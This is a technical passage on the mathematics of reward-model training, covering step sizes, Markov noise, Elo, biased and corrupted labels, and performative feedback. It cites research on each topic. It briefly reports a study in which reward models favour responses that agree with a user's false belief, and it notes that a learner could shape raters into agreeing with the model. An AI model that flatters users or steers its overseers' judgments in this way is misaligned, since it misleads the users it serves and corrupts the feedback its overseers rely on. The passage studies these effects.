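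The correlation term b_m is zero in this example because every comparison has the same slope. It appears when the strength of the pull back to θ∞ varies and is correlated with earlier noise. Lauand and colleagues give a linear example in which b_n and b_c are zero. The update direction is (W − 1)θ + 10 + W, where W has mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between successive steps. The mean field is 10 − θ, so the target is 10. After a run of high W, θ is above 10 and W is probably still high, which makes the pull back weaker than usual. The approximate formula predicts an average of 10 + 99α, which is 10.28 for α = 0.0028. Simulations gave 10.29.

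In reward learning, b_m can arise when prompts come topic by topic and the reward model misjudges whole topics. Randomising the order of the pairs removes b_m because the next pair is then independent of the current parameters, so the parameters cannot be systematically too high on the pairs that correct them least. If the rater's mood carries over from one pair to the next, it would still contribute to b_c.

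If there is no penalty and the labels are fresh and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, both b_m and b_c are zero, even if similar pairs arrive in long runs. Given the pairs, each earlier update has expected value zero at θ∞, so r is zero and only the curvature term remains.

### Averaging and extrapolation

Averaging the parameters over the later part of a run removes the fluctuations but not the average error, because the long-run mean of θ(k) is θ∞ + αb, where b is the sum of the three terms. Huo and colleagues' bound on the squared error of the average contains a fixed part α²‖b‖², a part proportional to τ divided by the number of averaged updates, and a part that depends on the starting point and decays quickly.

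For the rater with two moods and α = 0.1, the systematic error is 0.032, while a single θ(k) has a standard deviation of 0.33. Averaging the θ(k) reduces the standard deviation to 0.032 after about 13,000 labels. Beyond that, the systematic error is larger than the standard deviation, and more labels help little.

Richardson–Romberg extrapolation cancels the leading part of this error. The developer trains two copies of the reward model on the same labels, one with step α and one with step 2α, and averages each over time. The averages approach θ∞ + αb and θ∞ + 2αb, and therefore

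2(θ∞ + αb) − (θ∞ + 2αb) = θ∞.

In the example, steps of 0.1 and 0.2 give average gaps of 1.418 and 1.450. Twice the first gap minus the second is 1.386, which still includes the smaller terms. The method needs no extra labels, but it doubles the computation, and Lauand and colleagues note that little is known about its effect on the variance.

Huo and colleagues tested extrapolation on logistic regression with one feature. Each value of the feature was 0.9 times the previous one plus Gaussian noise, the true weight was 1, and the penalty was 0.0001. In runs of 10 million updates with step sizes of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the error of the averaged weight was roughly proportional to the step size, and extrapolation reduced it. In another 1,000 runs with a step size of 0.8, the averages closely followed a normal distribution.

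Serially correlated features did not necessarily cause a larger error than independent ones. Huo and colleagues say this is because the three terms may have opposite signs. But the experiment drew each label independently given its feature, so the formulas make b_m and b_c almost zero in both cases. The experiment therefore tests the curvature term and the extrapolation, but hardly tests the effect of carry-over in raters' answers. The Gaussian feature is also unbounded, so the experiment falls outside the theorem's assumptions.

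### For and against fixed steps

Lauand and colleagues argue for fixed steps mainly in optimisation problems with many local minima, where large steps keep the search moving. If the noise is additive (it does not depend on θ), the time average of the mean field goes to zero even when the parameters never settle near one solution. Averaging the parameters makes no sense when a run moves between several minima. Their examples use artificial noise that the designer adds to explore the loss and can choose so that successive terms largely cancel, but a developer can't control noise from raters in this way.

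Their argument against fixed steps depends on correlated noise that multiplies the parameters. In the example with a target of 10, they tried five fixed steps from 0.0005 to 0.5, and only 0.0028 worked well. With the smallest step, the run ended before the parameters reached their stationary distribution, while larger steps increased the bias. All five shrinking schedules had about the same variance as the best fixed step, with less bias. In a reinforcement-learning example with 500,000 updates per run, bias appeared to dominate the error for steps above 0.001.

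For a reward model with a single, fixed θ∞, these results favour shrinking steps with averaging. However, the parameters in a shrinking-step run are highly correlated over time, which makes their variance hard to estimate. According to Huo and colleagues, fixed steps with extrapolation can give more reliable confidence intervals.

### Elo ratings as a constant-step update

A single chess game can typically change a player's Elo rating by at most 10 to 40 points. On the usual scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. A maximum change of 20 points therefore corresponds to α = 0.115. The formula √(α/2) predicts that ratings in a large pool fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 42 points, even if nobody's skill changes.

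Cortez and Tossounian prove convergence by updating two sets of ratings with the same games and results. If the gap between two players is larger in the first set, that set predicts a better score for the higher-rated player, so after any given result that player gains less, or loses more, than in the second set. The two gaps move closer together, and the total squared distance between the sets never increases. This effect nearly disappears at very large ratings, where the logistic curve is almost flat, but Cortez and Tossounian show that the updates tend to shrink large ratings and that extreme ratings are exponentially rare in the long run. The ratings still have no upper limit, since a long enough winning streak can take a player past any value.

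Although the ratings are biased, each player's average predicted score over all opponents equals their true expected score. This follows from stationarity, because the average rating stays constant only if the average update is zero. If two players only play each other and the stronger wins 80% of games, the true gap between their ratings is 241 points. With α = 0.115, the gap has an effective step of 0.23 because each game moves both ratings, and the estimated gap averages about 247 points. The bias of 6 points is small compared with the standard deviation of 59.

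Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti show that time-averaged Elo ratings can be about as accurate as the best offline estimates, up to a logarithmic factor, for a wide range of match schedules. Their bound depends on how quickly information about skill spreads through the pool, which depends on who plays whom. If two groups rarely meet, errors in the estimated skill difference between them take a long time to correct. They therefore design schedules by choosing match probabilities that make a related Markov chain mix as fast as possible. A developer who compares responses from several versions of a model faces a similar problem.

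### Following a moving target

All of these theorems assume a fixed target. To see what drift changes, suppose that the best value θ⋆ of one weight increases by δ with every label, that the mean field is −μ(θ − θ⋆) near the target, and that the noise ξ(k) is independent with variance σ². The error e(k) = θ(k) − θ⋆(k) then follows

e(k+1) = (1 − αμ)e(k) + αξ(k) − δ.

In the long run, the average error m satisfies m = (1 − αμ)m − δ, so m = −δ/(αμ). The weight lags behind its target by a constant distance. The variance v satisfies v = (1 − αμ)²v + α²σ², which gives v ≈ ασ²/(2μ) when αμ is small. Together,

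mean squared error ≈ (δ/(αμ))² + ασ²/(2μ).

A larger step reduces the lag but increases the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives −2δ²/(α³μ²) + σ²/(2μ) = 0, and hence

α = (4δ²/(μσ²))^(1/3).

At this step size, the squared lag is half the variance. For δ = 0.0001, μ = 0.1 and σ² = 0.25, the best step size is about 0.012. The table shows the errors for this and other step sizes.

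| Step α | Lag | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.003 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 0.012 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A step size four times too small does more harm here than one four times too large. With shrinking steps α(k) = k^(−0.75) and the same δ and μ, a weight that starts on target lags the target by about 0.97 after 20,000 labels, nearly half the distance the target has moved.

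Serial correlation in the noise makes the best step size smaller, because the long-run variance replaces σ². If a rater's moods raise this variance from 0.25 to 0.43, the best step size falls from 0.012 to 0.010.

The pattern of drift matters much more. Suppose the target takes independent random steps with mean zero and standard deviation δ, instead of always moving in the same direction. The squared error is then about (δ²/α + ασ²)/(2μ), and the best step size is δ/σ. With the same numbers, the best step size is 0.0002, about 60 times smaller than for steady drift, because random movements partly cancel and the target moves much less overall.

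Extrapolation can make the estimate worse when preferences drift. The run with step α lags by δ/(αμ) and the run with step 2α lags by half as much, so the extrapolated estimate lags by 2 − 1/2 = 1.5 times δ/(αμ). The bias that extrapolation removes is small, and for the rater with two moods it would be about 0.004 at α = 0.012, compared with a lag of 0.08. Averaging over a long run also adds lag because it includes old preferences.

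### Theorems for changing preferences

Some forms of drift technically satisfy the assumptions of the theorems for Markov noise. Suppose raters alternate between strict and lenient standards, and each period lasts 50,000 labels on average. If the labelling model does not influence these changes, the standards form a Markov chain with a very long mixing time. The theorem of Huo and colleagues then requires a step small enough to average over many periods, and its θ∞ is a compromise between the two standards. A developer who wants the current standard needs a larger step. With α = 0.012 and μ = 0.1, the weight adapts over about 1/(αμ) = 830 labels, which is fast enough to follow each change, but the theorem does not cover that step. The same mathematical model can describe changes in mood that a developer wants to average out or changes in preference that the developer wants to follow.

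Results for changing skills are more limited. Cortez and Tossounian mention extensions of Elo in which players' strengths change randomly after games, but they keep skills constant because changing skills would make their own analysis much harder. The extensions use equations for the distribution of ratings in a very large league with small steps, so they do not bound the error of one reward model trained on one stream of labels. Kwon, Dotson and colleagues, in *Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation*, prove convergence to a stationary distribution for coupled linear updates with constant steps, which is a different problem from following a moving target. The tracking formula above addresses drift directly, but it is an approximation for one weight near its target and assumes steady drift.

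To use the formula, a developer must estimate δ, which they can do by showing raters old pairs again without telling them. Suppose the share of raters who prefer A in such a pair falls from 70% to 65% over 50,000 labels. The reward gap then falls from 0.847 to 0.619, or about 0.0000046 per label. With the same μ and σ² as before, the best step is 0.0015. With 2,000 answers at each time, the drop of 5 percentage points has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the estimate of δ is rough. However, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two raises the mean squared error by only 19% to 26%.

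## Biased feedback and the point the updates reach

Smaller steps reduce the average error from a constant step size, but they do not correct errors in the labels. A convergence theorem shows that the updates settle, but the point they reach may not match what people value.

### The pseudo-true parameter

Let p(z) be the probability that raters choose the first of two responses whose features differ by z. The mean field of the unpenalised update is

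h(θ) = E[(p(z) − σ(z·θ)) z].

It depends on what raters choose, whatever their reasons. Statisticians call its zero the pseudo-true parameter: the best fit within the model class to the labels people give, which may differ from what they value. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, make "best fit" precise. The expected log-loss equals a constant plus the average, over the pairs in the data, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence

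p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where p is the actual choice probability and q = σ(z·θ) is the predicted one. If some θ predicts every probability correctly, the divergence is zero there. Otherwise some prediction error remains however many labels arrive. For a linear reward model with independent comparisons, *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proves that the best fit is unique if the comparisons cover every direction and the expected loss attains its minimum. The theorems for Markov noise also lead to this point, except that an L2 penalty shifts it towards the origin.

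Pukdee and colleagues tested reward learning on synthetic preferences that no Bradley–Terry model can reproduce but whose best Bradley–Terry fit they knew. As the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the error in the learned rewards, measured against that best fit, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The predicted choice probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the preferences did follow a Bradley–Terry model.

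The best fit also depends on which model of choice the developer assumes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studied comparisons between short stretches of behaviour in a task where each step scores −1. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both total −2, so a model based on total reward predicts that people will choose each equally often. People tend to prefer the steps towards the goal. A model based on regret, the shortfall from optimal behaviour, predicted their choices better. The regret model also identifies a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one when given unlimited preferences that follow it. The total-reward model can fail to do this even with unlimited preferences that follow the total-reward model.

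### Coin flips and a length bonus

To separate bias from dependence, suppose that every label is independent. The true reward gap between A and B is 2, so an attentive rater chooses A with probability 0.881. Now let half the labels be coin flips. The overall rate falls to

0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.690,

and the learned gap converges to log(0.690/0.310), or about 0.80. After 100 labels the estimate has a standard error of 0.22, and after 10,000 labels 0.02. More data make the learner more certain of the wrong gap.

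The second distortion replaces the coin flips with a fixed bonus, so raters judge as if the longer response had 1 extra unit of reward. The table shows both distortions when A is the better response and B is the longer one.

| True gap, A minus B | Rate for A, half coin flips | Learned gap | Rate for A, length bonus | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.561 | 0.25 | 0.378 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.616 | 0.47 | 0.500 | 0 |
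| 2 | 0.690 | 0.80 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.741 | 1.05 | 0.953 | 3 |

Labels chosen by coin flip pull the rate at which the better response is preferred towards one half but never past it, so they cannot reverse the ranking of two responses. A bonus for length reverses the ranking whenever the worse response is longer and the bonus exceeds the true difference in reward.

With more than two responses to rank, coin-flip answers can reverse a ranking even when they are equally common on every pair, because they shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. Suppose A, B, C and D have rewards 4, 3.9, 2 and 0, and raters compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. The learned gap between A and D is 1.05, but the learned gap between B and D is 0.78 + 0.80 = 1.58, so B ends up above A. Frequent direct comparisons of A and B would correct this. The pseudo-true parameter therefore depends on which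 pairs the developer shows as well as on the raters. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for raters whose attention varies between pairs. When choices are close to even, the fitted rewards are approximately a least-squares fit to the raters' log-odds, weighted by how often each pair appears. In one three-item example from the paper, the fit ranks B above A although A is best on reflection.

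The length bonus is also hard to detect. A reward model with a feature for length can represent the bonus exactly by adding 1 to that feature's weight, so checking the residuals does not reveal it.

Reinforcement learning can turn a small bonus into a large change in behaviour. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) shows that adding c to the reward for responses with some attribute multiplies the optimal policy's odds of giving such a response, relative to the same response without the attribute, by exp(c/β). Here β is the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrative shift from 50% to 53% corresponds to c = 0.12. With β = 0.02, the odds rise by a factor of about 400 if training reaches the exact optimum.

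Agreement with the user can earn a bonus in the same way as length. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses when a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons gives agreeing responses a higher average reward than correcting ones, on prompts where the user states a false belief. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, this happens when the average log-odds of an agreeing response winning are positive. The type of response that wins most comparisons can still have the lower average reward. Suppose an agreeing response wins 60% of the time against nine in ten corrections and 1% of the time against the tenth. It wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so corrections receive the higher average reward.

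Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Because this test measured finished reward models, it does not prove that raters caused the bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which tested several biases, including length, preference models' choices differed from the majority human choice in 39.4% of evaluations. This suggests that training can magnify small regularities in the labels.

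### Bounds for a persistent bias

The same run can be analysed with a different target. Let f be the expected loss under accurate labels, including any penalty, and treat the labelling error as a bias in its gradient:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − α(k) [∇f(θ(k)) + ζ(k) + b(k)].

Here ζ(k) is noise that averages out and b(k) is a bias that need not. Tadić and Doucet (2017), in *Asymptotic Bias of Stochastic Gradient Search*, prove that the parameters end up in a neighbourhood of the stationary points of f, whose size depends on B, the long-run upper limit of ‖b(k)‖. Their theorem needs four conditions:

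- The step sizes go to zero and have an infinite sum.
- The sums of α(k)ζ(k) over any fixed stretch of the differential equation's time go to zero.
- The bias stays bounded.
- The parameters stay in a bounded region.

The conclusion is stronger when f is smoother. If its gradient is only locally Lipschitz, the neighbourhood surrounds a possibly larger set, made up of the points to which the differential equation can return under arbitrarily small disturbances. The neighbourhood still shrinks to that set as B goes to zero. If f is analytic, meaning that a power series represents it near every point, the gradient is eventually at most of order √B and the distance to a stationary point at most of order B^r, for some r between 0 and 1. The penalised log-loss with bounded features is analytic, and the elementary bound on θ gives stability, but the constants and the exponent r are hard to calculate.

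For the penalised linear model, a direct argument gives an explicit bound. Let θ̄ be the solution under accurate labels and θ∞ the solution under biased ones. At θ∞ the gradient of f and the bias cancel. The penalty makes the gradient grow by at least λ for each unit of distance from θ̄, so

‖θ∞ − θ̄‖ ≤ B/λ.

In the coin-flip example with one feature and λ = 0.1, B is 0.19 and the bound is 1.9. The actual solutions, 1.17 and 0.55, are 0.62 apart.

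Karimi, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Stochastic Approximation Scheme*, bound the error after a finite number of updates, and their loss need not be convex. Write G(θ) = ∇f(θ) + b(θ) for the average direction that the update subtracts. They assume that ∇f is Lipschitz and that constants c₀ ≥ 0 and c₁ > 0 exist with

c₀ + c₁ ∇f(θ)·G(θ) ≥ ‖G(θ)‖².

If the bias never exceeds B, this condition holds with c₀ = B² and c₁ = 2. If the step sizes are proportional to 1/√k and small enough, the expected value of ‖G‖² after n updates is of order c₀ + log(n)/√n. The bound applies to an iterate drawn at random from the run, with probability proportional to its step size. Collecting more labels shrinks the second term toward zero but does not reduce c₀.

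The bound is on G, and a small G does not imply a small ∇f. In the coin-flip example without a penalty, the labelling error cancels ∇f, so G goes to zero while ∇f stays at 0.19 in size. Karimi and colleagues state a separate condition that limits ∇f in terms of G, but its constant also contains the bias.

Their theorem covers martingale-difference noise and Markov noise, including chains whose transitions depend on θ. The Markov version requires bounded noise and a solution to the Poisson equation that changes smoothly with θ. Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, drop the bounded-noise condition for strongly convex losses. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) extends the theory to adaptive step sizes.

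### Correlated tastes and three-way choices

Even accurate labels may leave out information about what people value. Raters who like one detailed answer may tend to like others, so the utilities of those answers are correlated across raters. A probit model represents this correlation by drawing the utilities of all n responses from a joint normal distribution with means μ and covariance matrix Σ. The rater then chooses the response with the highest utility.

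*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairwise comparisons cannot identify Σ. For three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of μ and Σ give the same probabilities for every pair. For example, when the means are equal, each response wins each comparison with probability one half, whatever the correlations.

Best-of-three choices identify both μ and Σ. Suppose A, B and C have equal means and variances, so that raters split evenly on every pair whether or not the utilities are correlated. If the utilities are independent, a third of raters choose each option as their favourite. If A and B have a correlation of 0.8 and C is independent of both, 43% choose C and 29% choose each of A and B, because raters who dislike A usually dislike B as well.

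Choices identify μ and Σ only up to a normalisation, since adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying all of them by a positive number, changes no choice. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues therefore set the sum of the means and the row sums of Σ to zero and fix the total variance. They also assume no further redundancy among the utilities. A length bonus would remain in μ, because three-way choices provide no more evidence than pairwise ones about why raters like length.

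The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports the related result that a learner cannot identify hidden types of rater from pairwise labels alone and needs rankings of three or more responses. Both results concern comparisons that are not linked to each other. If the log records that one rater compared C with A and then with B, and the rater's utilities did not change in between, the two labels together show whether C was the favourite. OpenAI's InstructGPT rankings contain this information, but a loss that treats them as a sum of pairs discards it.

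### Trusted labels

A developer can correct a large set of cheap labels with a small set of trusted ones. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to DPO, with AI labels as the cheap source and human labels as the trusted one. Applied to the reward update, with ŷ for a cheap label and y for a trusted one, their correction gives the mean field

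E[(ŷ − σ(z·θ)) z] + E[w (y − ŷ) z].

The second average runs over the trusted set, where each comparison has both labels. The weight w is a response pair's frequency in the large set divided by its frequency in the trusted set. The two ŷ terms cancel on average, leaving the mean field of the trusted labels. In the coin-flip example, the correction adds 0.190 to the observed rate of 0.690 and restores 0.881.

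The method requires the trusted set to include every kind of pair in the large set, a condition called overlap. It also assumes that the model class contains the true reward and that the trusted labels are correct. It cannot identify a bias that the trusted raters share. Xia and colleagues bound the loss in reward by three terms. The first shrinks as the number of labels in the large set grows. The second is proportional to √(ν/n), where n is the number of trusted labels and ν is the rate at which the two sources disagree. The third comes from errors in estimating w.

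When the cheap labels often disagree with the trusted ones, using them can make the estimate less precise. In the coin-flip example with 400 trusted labels, the corrected rate has a standard error of at least 0.023, compared with 0.016 for the trusted labels alone. But for a pair that splits evenly, with 10% disagreement and no net bias, the correction makes 400 trusted labels as informative as about 1,000.

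In the experiments, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random, then restored the correct label for 20% of the data. When writing positive film reviews, the corrected method beat the starting model in 93.3% of comparisons, compared with 83.9% for ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and 96.1% for DPO with all labels correct. Neither baseline trained on the trusted labels alone, which may have done well given how often the noisy labels were wrong. Random flips are also less like a systematic preference for longer responses than like random noise, so the experiment hardly tests whether the method corrects a directional bias.

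### Terms for individual raters

Another remedy models each rater k as having a bias b(k) towards an attribute such as length. The log-odds of choosing the first response are then the reward gap, plus b(k) if only the first response has the attribute or minus b(k) if only the second has it. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if shared comparisons link all the raters, the labels determine the differences between raters' biases but not their average. The average stays unknown because adding a constant c to the reward for the attribute and subtracting c from every b(k) changes no predicted choice.

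Suppose three raters act as if length were worth 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Length may be worthless and all three raters biased, or it may be worth 0.5 and the first rater unbiased. Both explanations fit the labels equally well. An L2 penalty would select one solution, but the labels would give no reason to prefer it. For example, if the raters shared one bias term, and the penalty applied equally to that term and the length weight, it would split a total effect of 1 evenly between value and bias.

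Ferrara and colleagues make the choice explicit. By default, training starts from the reference policy with all biases at zero, which tends to keep the attribute about as common as it was in that policy. The developer can also set a target rate for the attribute. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the average bias from a few raters known to be unbiased, which requires the same trust as the correction with trusted labels.

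In a test of the method on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators, the longer response won with log-odds of 0.99 when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Ordinary DPO made a small model's responses 96 tokens longer on average, and the rater terms removed 45–51% of that increase. Nobody knows the right length, so this does not show that the method removed the right amount. On data with planted biases, the method removed 81–95% of the resulting shift. It cannot correct for an attribute that the developer has not declared.

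### Random order and corrupted labels

Randomising which response appears on the left protects the ranking from position bias. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video models, randomises the sides separately for each pair in its human study. If the left side has a bonus of 1 and the true gap is 2, the better response wins with probability 0.953 on the left and 0.731 on the right. The average is 0.842, which gives a learned gap of 1.67, so the ranking is correct but the gap is too small. Adding a feature for position recovers the gap of 2 exactly if the position bonus is the same for every pair. Neither step corrects length bias, because a response has the same length on either side.

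Other estimators model unreliable raters directly. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a model in which a rater reports the Bradley–Terry choice with probability q and the opposite choice otherwise:

P(A preferred to B) = qσ(u) + (1 − q)σ(−u),

where u is the true gap. Half coin flips corresponds to q = 0.75. A developer who knows q can solve for u and recover the gap of 2. With one pair and unknown q, attentive raters with a weak preference, u = 0.80, fit the same 69%. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this distinction matters, because a weak preference is a usable signal while an answer without any preference behind it is not.

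Asking raters the same question twice can help separate the two explanations if the coin flips come from particular raters. If half the raters always flip coins, raters repeat their earlier answer 65% of the time on average, compared with 57% if everyone has the same weak preference. Repeating the question does not help if every rater flips a coin independently half the time. It is still possible to estimate q from several pairs, because q compresses large gaps, but only if the Bradley–Terry model is otherwise correct.

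*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) learns rewards and raters' reliability together. Models that allow raters to be systematically wrong can't determine the sign of the rewards from feedback alone, because negating every reward and replacing every rater's reliability q with 1 − q leaves the predictions unchanged. To settle the sign, the developer must either assume that most raters do better than chance or know one who does.

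Estimators that tolerate arbitrary corruption work only if the share of corrupted labels is limited. Suppose raters prefer response A to response B 55% of the time, and someone changes 10% of all labels from A to B. The data then look exactly like uncorrupted labels from raters who prefer A 45% of the time, so no estimator can determine which response is better. A length bonus of 1 changes 23% of the labels when two equally good responses differ in length. An estimator designed for 5% corruption would include the bonus in its estimate of the raters' preferences.

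## Feedback that changes with the model

A length bonus shifts the point that the updates approach, but the point then stays fixed. The point can keep moving if the model influences its own data by changing which responses raters compare or how they judge them.

### Stable and optimal points

Let 𝒟(θ) be the long-run distribution of comparisons and labels when a developer deploys the model θ, and let ℓ(θ; s) be the loss of θ on one labelled comparison s. A performatively stable point θ_PS is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces:

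θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(θ; s)], with s drawn from 𝒟(θ_PS).

A performatively optimal point θ_PO has the lowest loss when each candidate faces the data that it would produce itself:

θ_PO = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(θ; s)], with s drawn from 𝒟(θ).

A developer who deploys the stable point θ_PS, collects new data and retrains gets θ_PS back. Each gradient is computed with the current data held fixed and omits the effect of θ on future data, so reward updates target a stable point rather than an optimal one.

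The two points can be far apart. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses labels that partly follow the deployed model. For a single pair, A and B, with learned reward gap u, suppose raters choose A with probability σ(a + bu), where a is their own opinion and b is how strongly they follow the model. The average update is proportional to σ(a + bu) − σ(u), which is zero when u = a + bu, so the stable gap is a/(1 − b). If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the stable gap is 2, and raters choose A 88% of the time, as the model predicts, compared with 73% without the model's influence.

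The log-loss at this stable point is 0.37. A larger gap would make the raters more unanimous and so easier to predict. At a gap of 5 the loss is 0.15, and it keeps falling towards zero as the gap grows, so no finite point is optimal for prediction error. A developer who minimised this loss would be teaching the raters to agree with the model.

If b is the same for every response, the stable rewards are the raters' own rewards multiplied by 1/(1 − b), and the ranking is correct. Hardt also lets the strength of feedback vary, which can change the ranking. Suppose raters compare responses A and B with a fixed third response. In the raters' own rewards, A is ahead of the third response by 1 and B is ahead by 0.8. If b is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, the stable gaps are 1.25 and 1.6, so B ranks above A.

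Two rounds of retraining are enough to recover the raters' own opinion if a and b stay constant and each round has plenty of data. In the example, the gap goes from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5. The second change is half the first, so b = 0.5 and a = 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.

When b exceeds 1, the average update moves away from the equilibrium. With a = 1 and b = 2, the equilibrium is −1, and any gap above it grows without bound. For squared loss, Hardt proves that either a strong enough L2 penalty or rescaling the rewards to a fixed size after each round restores convergence. The direction of the limit then matches the raters' own opinion if the feedback is equally strong for all responses.

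### Li and Wai's theorem

Many analyses of such feedback assume that the data at each step are drawn independently from 𝒟(θ(k)), as if people adapted to each new model at once. Li and Wai model people as adapting gradually. Their motivating example is a loan applicant who needs months to build the credit history that a new scoring model rewards. Raters may likewise need time to adjust to a new policy.

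At each step the state of the data source moves from s(k) to s(k+1), with transition probabilities that depend on θ(k). The learner then takes one gradient step:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − α(k) ∇ℓ(θ(k); s(k+1)).

Such states form a controlled Markov chain. If θ stayed fixed, their distribution would approach 𝒟(θ). Because θ changes at every step, the data always lag behind the model.

The theorem makes six assumptions:

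- The loss on every data point is strongly convex in θ, with curvature at least μ in every direction.
- The gradient changes by at most L times the combined change in θ and in the data.
- The gradient on any one data point differs from the average gradient under 𝒟(θ_PS) by at most a constant times 1 + ‖θ − θ_PS‖.
- The Poisson equation has a solution for every θ, which is true if the chain forgets its starting state geometrically fast.
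- That solution, averaged over the chain's next state, changes smoothly with θ.
- The Wasserstein distance between 𝒟(θ) and 𝒟(θ′) is at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. This distance is the least average distance by which one must move the data points to turn one distribution into the other, so ε measures how sensitive the data are to the model.

If ε < μ/L and the steps are small and decrease gradually, then

E‖θ(k) − θ_PS‖² ≤ ‖θ(0) − θ_PS‖² Π_{i<k} (1 − α(i)(μ − Lε)/2) + Cα(k−1).

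The product removes the influence of the starting point. With step sizes a/(k+b) and suitable constants a and b, the whole bound falls like 1/k. With a constant step size, an error of order α remains. The constant C grows with the gradient noise, with the chain's mixing time, and as ε approaches μ/L.

The proof expands ‖θ(k+1) − θ_PS‖² and splits the gradient into parts. If the data came from 𝒟(θ_PS), strong convexity would pull θ(k) towards θ_PS with strength at least μ. Using the current model shifts the data to 𝒟(θ(k)), which changes the average gradient by at most Lε‖θ(k) − θ_PS‖. The net pull therefore has strength at least μ − Lε, which is positive when ε < μ/L.

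The remaining term is the difference between the gradient at s(k+1) and its average over 𝒟(θ(k)). If the data were independent, this difference would have zero mean and the proof would be complete. For the chain, Li and Wai use the Poisson equation to split it into a martingale difference and terms that nearly cancel. The transition probabilities change between updates, which adds another term, and the fifth assumption keeps that term to order α(k). The gradients may grow with the distance from θ_PS, so the bound on the current error contains earlier errors. Small enough steps stop these errors from compounding, so the theorem needs neither a projection nor a prior assumption of stability.

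### Two experiments and a weaker theorem

In Li and Wai's simplest example, the learner estimates a mean from normally distributed data with mean 10 + 0.1θ and standard deviation 50. The loss is (s − θ)²/2, so μ = L = 1 and ε = 0.1. The stable point satisfies θ = 10 + 0.1θ, so θ = 10/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 11.1. A learner that starts at 0 and fully refits the mean in each round gets 10, 11, 11.1 and so on. The stable point is also optimal in this example, because the expected loss of θ on its own data is lowest there.

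Li and Wai made the data lag by setting each observation to 1 − ρ times the previous one plus ρ times a new draw. The squared error fell at a rate of 1/k both for this chain and for independent data. The error was smaller for smaller ρ, which they attribute to the lower variance of the averaged observations. This advantage should fade once the steps are much smaller than ρ, because the long-run variance is the same for every ρ.

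Their other experiment used a public credit-scoring dataset and logistic regression with L2 regularization. Simulated applicants changed their features to improve their scores, with a penalty that grew with the square of the change. Before each update, five applicants took one small step towards their best response, and the learner then sampled one applicant at random. With a sensitivity parameter of 0.01, the parameters approached the stable point, slightly more slowly when applicants adapted more slowly. In a variant with a more complicated best response, the error also fell, and fell faster per round of adaptation when the learner made more updates in each round. The applicants followed the assumed rules exactly, so the experiment supports the theorem but does not measure how sensitive people are.

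Reward models with many trainable layers do not have strongly convex losses. For such models Li and Wai apply the bound of Karimi and colleagues to the performative loss, which is the expected loss of θ on its own data. With steps proportional to 1/√k, the expected squared gradient of this loss at a randomly chosen one of the first K iterates is of order

log(K)/√K + c₀,

where c₀ now measures how strongly the distribution of the data responds to θ. The result requires bounded gradient noise and a smooth performative loss, and it concerns stationary points of that loss, not performatively stable points.

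### The condition for a reward update

With λ = 0.01 and feature differences of length at most 1, the penalised reward update has μ = 0.01. This is because one comparison has curvature only along z, and the penalty supplies the only curvature in all other directions. The logistic curve adds as much as 1/4 to the rate at which the gradient changes with θ, so L is at least 0.26. The theorem therefore requires ε < 0.01/0.26, or about 0.04.

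The true limit is lower because L must also bound how the gradient changes with the data. Changing a label from 0 to 1 moves the data by 1 and changes the gradient by z, whose length can be 1. This makes L at least 1, so ε must be below 0.01. If only the labels respond to the model, it is enough that moving θ by 1 changes the choice probabilities by less than one percentage point on average.

We can estimate this sensitivity from the randomised comparison between raters accustomed to the old model and raters accustomed to the new one. If θ differs by 0.5 between the models and the two groups' answers differ by 2 percentage points, the sensitivity is about 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, four times the limit.

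The updates may still converge when the limit is exceeded. In the single-pair example with labels σ(a + bu), the choice probability changes by at most b/4 per unit of u, so the theorem requires b < 0.04. Without a penalty, the average update moves u towards a/(1 − b) for every b between 0 and 1. The theorem is stricter because it uses the worst-case curvature and assumes nothing about the direction in which the raters respond.

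### Policies that react sharply to small changes in reward

The policy can be far more sensitive than the raters. With a KL penalty of weight β for leaving the reference policy π_ref, the optimal policy is

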